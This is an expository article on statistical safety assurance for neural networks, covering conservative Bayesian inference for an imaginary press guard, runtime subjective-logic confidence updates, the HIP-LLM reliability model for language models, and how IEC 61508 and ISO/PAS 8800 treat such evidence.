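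The framework includes a template for the first of these. Its bottom level is a verification result which implies that the generalisation error is at most ε. One goal above it is the claim that the assessor has confidence θ in that result. Another is the claim that monitoring in use will check the assumptions behind it, such as that the real environment resembles the one the engineers assumed in their proofs. The goal about θ is the weakest part of the template because nobody has a rigorous way to support it.

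The model's assumptions also need more work than the framework gives them. Zhao and colleagues name two, that demands are i.i.d. and that the operational profile stays constant, and suggest research that might justify or relax them. They mention a belief that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but ask for further studies. Salako and Zhao later contradicted that belief by showing that even a small doubt about positive dependence can limit the confidence that a long failure-free record supports. Anyone who uses the template therefore now has to argue for independence explicitly.

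The argument doesn't have to be complete before the network enters service. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the operator accepts the risk of using a system with insufficient evidence of its safety, but restricts its use to limit that risk. The operator can relax the restrictions as confidence grows.

### The goals left undeveloped

The safety argument puts robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy under a single undeveloped goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating them like reliability, by defining a probability for each, obtaining a prior from the lifecycle and updating it in operation. They give the most detail for interpretability, which they measure as the probability that an explanation of the network's decision agrees with a human's explanation. For the press guard, an explanation might highlight the pixels that led to the label "person", and a reviewer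 would check that they show an arm and not its shadow. The reviewer would have to do this for every demand in the sample, so the data would accumulate slowly.

Fairness fits the method less well because it compares groups of people. Suppose one worker has a prosthetic hand and makes 2% of the entries. If the guard misses 4% of that worker's entries and 1 in 10,000 of everybody else's, its pfd is 0.0009, which meets the bound of 0.001. But the guard is 400 times as likely to miss an entry by this worker as one by a colleague. An assessor would need a separate claim for each group, with enough data to support it.

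The privacy question is whether an observer can find out that a particular person's picture was in the training data. This depends on how the developers trained the network and what the observer can see, not on the next demand, so a record of successful entries provides no evidence about privacy.

The framework covers only networks that don't change in operation and contains no full case study. Zhao and colleagues present it as a supplement to other safety arguments. They agree with the safety engineer Philip Koopman and his co-authors that a credible safety case needs several kinds of evidence.

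### A compact argument for the press guard

The table sets out an argument for an imaginary installation where the factory requires 95% confidence in the bound. All the evidence is invented.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The guard is safe enough for one press line with a light curtain as backup | A hazard study and the steps below | The study may have missed a hazard |
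| 2. Bound | A pfd of at most 0.001 keeps injuries below one per 1,000 press-years | Counts of entries, and tests of the curtain on entries the network missed | There were few such misses to test the curtain on |
| 3. Prior | Before the test, there was 90% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001 | Robustness tests, 60,000 simulated entries with two misses, and an expert panel | Nobody has checked the panel's judgement at such low rates |
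| 4. Record | The guard handled 2,000 entries without a miss | The log, the curtain's signals and a video review of each entry | Reviewers may overlook the cases that the network finds hard |
| 5. Dependence | The chance of positive dependence between entries is at most 1% | Sixty workers made the entries over 100 days | They all wore gloves from one supplier |
| 6. Other assumptions | The test matched real use, reviewers caught every miss, and the software didn't change | A site log, a trial of the reviewers on known misses, and a check of the installed files | A 2% chance that one of these is wrong |
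| 7. Result | Confidence in the bound is at least 95.1% | The worst-case formula, which a second person recalculated | Both people may have misread the log |
| 8. Service | Staff will notice if conditions change | Alarms for glare, new clothing and curtain signals without a response | A change that nobody thought to measure |

If the assumptions in step 6 hold, the worst-case confidence is 97.1%. After the test, the assessor is 98% sure that they hold, so the overall confidence in step 7 is at least $0.98 \times 0.971$, or 95.1%. In many arguments, the assessor would report the 97.1% and list the assumptions without allowing for the chance that one is false. Here, raising that chance from 2% to 3% would lower the result to 94.2%, below the target.

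### What a sceptical reviewer would look for

A reviewer should first work out how much the argument depends on the prior. With everything else unchanged, the smallest θ that reaches 95% is 0.893. The panel's figure of 0.9 is only just above that, so the reviewer should ask whether the panel knew what figure the project needed.

Suppose the reviewer then finds one of three errors. The table shows how each would change the result.

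| What the reviewer finds | Reported confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The panel had seen the first 1,000 test entries when it set θ | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| The panel first chose 0.7 and raised it to 0.9 after the test | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| The required bound is now 0.0005, but nobody recalculated | 95.1% | 92.6% |

In the first case, the same 1,000 successes helped to justify θ and then counted again in the test. If the panel can't set θ again without them, only the other 1,000 can count as operational data, and the guard needs about 900 more.

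This error is hard to spot when several teams have handled the evidence. Developers may use early field images to choose between versions of the network, then give the same images to the testing team. To find such overlaps, a reviewer needs a list of all the datasets, with when and why each was used.

If the panel changes θ in response to successes in the test, it effectively counts the test twice, because the formula already includes those successes. A dated record of the prior, held by somebody outside the project, makes such a change visible. The record should also contain the lowest possible pfd, the claim and ε, since a team could adjust any of these to make a disappointing result look acceptable.

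A team can also hide unfavourable results by reporting only the network that passed. If developers test ten networks, each with a pfd just above 0.001, and the results are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets through 2,000 entries without a miss. Failures among the other networks are evidence about the training process they share, and the assessor should account for them when setting θ.

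The third error can start with a reasonable correction elsewhere in the safety case. Suppose engineers find that the light curtain fails on 2% of the entries the network misses, not 1% as they had thought. The network's required bound then halves to 0.0005. The engineers update step 2 of the argument but leave the old confidence in step 7. The guard would need about 3,100 further entries, or five months, to reach 95% confidence in the new bound. A reviewer can catch this error by tracing every number in the result back to its current source.

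Even a correct result in step 7 doesn't establish step 1. A network that meets its bound may respond too late, or the camera may not cover the back of the press. The network may also raise so many false alarms that workers switch the guard off. If the guard is off for 1% of entries, the chance that it fails to protect somebody rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. The pfd from the test doesn't include this risk because the guard was on for every test entry. The reviewer should therefore not accept "safe enough" until the hazard study deals with these cases.

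Checking one network this way is manageable, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that argument templates and reliability models that engineers fill in by hand may not scale to large systems with several learned components.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

The argument for the press guard gives its confidence at one moment. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead revise the confidence in a claim continuously. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With $r$ observations in favour of the claim and $s$ against it, they are

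$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks in a driving simulator. Before the simulation, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increase the uncertainty to reflect doubts about the dataset.

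During the simulation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. This measure is a safety performance indicator, a term from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The method first adds the ten results to the existing opinion. If any were violations, it then moves some of the belief directly to disbelief.

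The second step makes a large difference. Suppose three of the ten frames are violations. Counting alone would lower the original opinion's belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The ten frames on their own give a disbelief of 0.25, and if the penalty moves that share out of belief, belief falls to about 0.72. In the simulation, belief dropped after violations and then recovered slowly.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from Bayesian updating. Their method guarantees that confidence grows while there are no violations and drops as soon as one occurs, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the network's failure probability.

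An assessor shouldn't read the belief as confidence that a requirement is met. In the starting opinion, the belief is 0.956, which is almost the same as the proportion of cones found and doesn't depend on how many the network is required to find. With a uniform prior, the same test results give about 93% confidence that the network finds at least 95% of cones, but less than 0.1% confidence that it finds at least 97%.

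The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, though they often show the same cones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to relax this assumption. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones, which are easy to get in a simulator but not on a road. At the press, the light curtain could provide some of the equivalent information.

These weaknesses matter less if the score is only an alarm. Staff could add human oversight or collect new training images when disbelief stays high for long enough. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues recommend keeping fast indicators, such as misses per frame, separate from slow ones, such as accident rates, to avoid counting the same events twice. For the press guard, CBI is the better basis for deciding whether to start using the line, and staff could then use a score like this to decide when to investigate.

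### Using a range of priors for language models

CBI covers every prior that agrees with the assessor's statements. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a narrower set in HIP-LLM, their model for assessing the reliability of language models. The assessor chooses a family of complete priors and gives a range for each of its settings, which produces a range of posterior predictions instead of a single one.

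They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. The prior is a beta distribution whose two parameters act like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses, and each can be anywhere from 1 to 3. The expected chance of heads is then between 0.29 and 0.43. They give a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most extreme combinations of the two parameters.

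HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy, grouped by domain. In the experiments, the coding domain contains basic Python problems and data-science problems, and the reasoning domain contains two reading-comprehension tests. Good results on one kind of coding task raise the expected reliability on the other kind but don't change the estimate for reasoning. HIP-LLM then weights each kind of task by how often users are expected to need it.

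Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. They report that all four have an expected chance of about 0.80 to 0.87 of getting the next task right, with Sonnet first and GPT-4o second. This ranking conflicts with the accuracies and weights they list, which give GPT-4o about 0.68, the lowest of the four, and the others 0.80 to 0.81.

They also compared HIP-LLM with simpler Bayesian methods on artificial data, where the true reliability was 0.586. With 1,900 tasks in the correct mix, a basic method estimated 0.578, and HIP-LLM gave a range of 0.574 to 0.582. HIP-LLM was no more accurate, but its range showed how much the estimate depended on the prior. With ten times as many tasks, they report a range of 0.578 to 0.580 for the median estimate and a 90% interval from 0.583 to 0.602. By their definitions, the medians must lie inside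 that interval, so at least one of these results is wrong.

The model applies only if each task starts in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. This excludes long conversations that run from one task into the next, and agents whose later tasks depend on earlier results. To test the effect of memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked about 300 questions in one continuous session. They then repeated their analysis with success rates of 0.940 and 0.945 in place of 0.915, and found that the results shifted smoothly. This shows what happens if memory changes the average success rate, but not what happens if one mistake makes the next more likely, which is the greater concern for a claim about a long run without failure.

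Even in fresh sessions, HIP-LLM's range is less conservative than a CBI result because it covers only one family of priors. The program also samples 160 combinations of settings in each domain, so the true range may be wider. This may not matter much when comparing language models, which fail often enough to provide plenty of data, but the shape of the prior could determine the result for a press guard with no recorded failures.

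| Method | What the assessor provides | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBI | A few statements about the pfd | No prior that agrees with them gives a worse prediction | Deciding whether to accept a system with few or no failures |
| Subjective-logic update | A starting opinion and limits for the monitor | Confidence drops at once after a violation | Alerting staff during operation |
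| HIP-LLM | A family of priors, ranges for its settings and a mix of tasks | The range covers the priors the program tried | Comparing language models for different users |

### What current standards accept

A reviewer also has to decide whether an argument meets the relevant standard. For industrial equipment such as the press guard, this is usually IEC 61508 or a standard based on it. The current edition, from 2010, allows past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, so the argument for a retrained network can't use its predecessor's record.

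The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. IEC says voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition revises the annex on systems that are "proven in use", adding explanations and examples. According to IEC, the software part also incorporates a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends it to the two highest grades of systematic capability. These grades express how well the development process has guarded against design faults.

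The safety argument for a learned component depends heavily on how the component is classified under ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. An image classifier is unlikely to be in class I, because nobody can write a complete specification for it or trace its decisions to its weights.

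BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a 2025 draft of the new edition's general part, covers class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. A draft of the software part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, also mentions class III, so the two drafts were inconsistent. According to ISO/IEC records, the third part of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

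Under these drafts, a clean operating record would not be enough to qualify a class II network. It could be part of the evidence, but how much weight it would carry is unsettled. Alexeev (2025), a functional-safety consultant, says that how much statistical testing such algorithms need is still quite an open question. Invanta's AI camera already has a SIL 1 certificate, so some certification is possible.

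The claim may also be in the wrong unit. IEC 61508 uses a pfd for safety functions needed no more than once a year and dangerous failures per hour for those needed more often. With a pfd of 0.001 and twenty entries a day, the press guard would fail about once in 1,200 hours, while even SIL 1 allows no more than one failure in 100,000 hours. With a light curtain that catches 99% of the network's misses, the combined system would fail once in 120,000 hours, just within the limit. An assessor who presents only the pfd would leave the certifier to work out whether the guard meets the hourly limit.

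A more specific document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, the older ISO 26262 still covers faults in the car's electronics, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle as starting with an assurance argument and safety requirements, before data collection and training. This order suits CBI, which also needs the claim to be stated before the results are seen.

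ISO/PAS 8800 has an obvious place for a claim about a network's failure probability, but the number has to come from elsewhere. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes engineers have already divided the risk allowed for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components, and argues that they can't yet do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. It also finds that statistical methods work largely the same way for learned and conventional components, though learned components need extra care with problems such as overfitting, where a network does worse on new inputs than on its training data.

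Work on a successor has begun. *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (ISO/IEC/ITU, February 2026) lists proposals to split the specification into parts, one for definitions and one for general requirements. Until the rules are firmer, a manufacturer who wants to rely on CBI should agree on the prior, the claim and the test plan with the certification body before testing starts, when neither side knows whether the network will fail.
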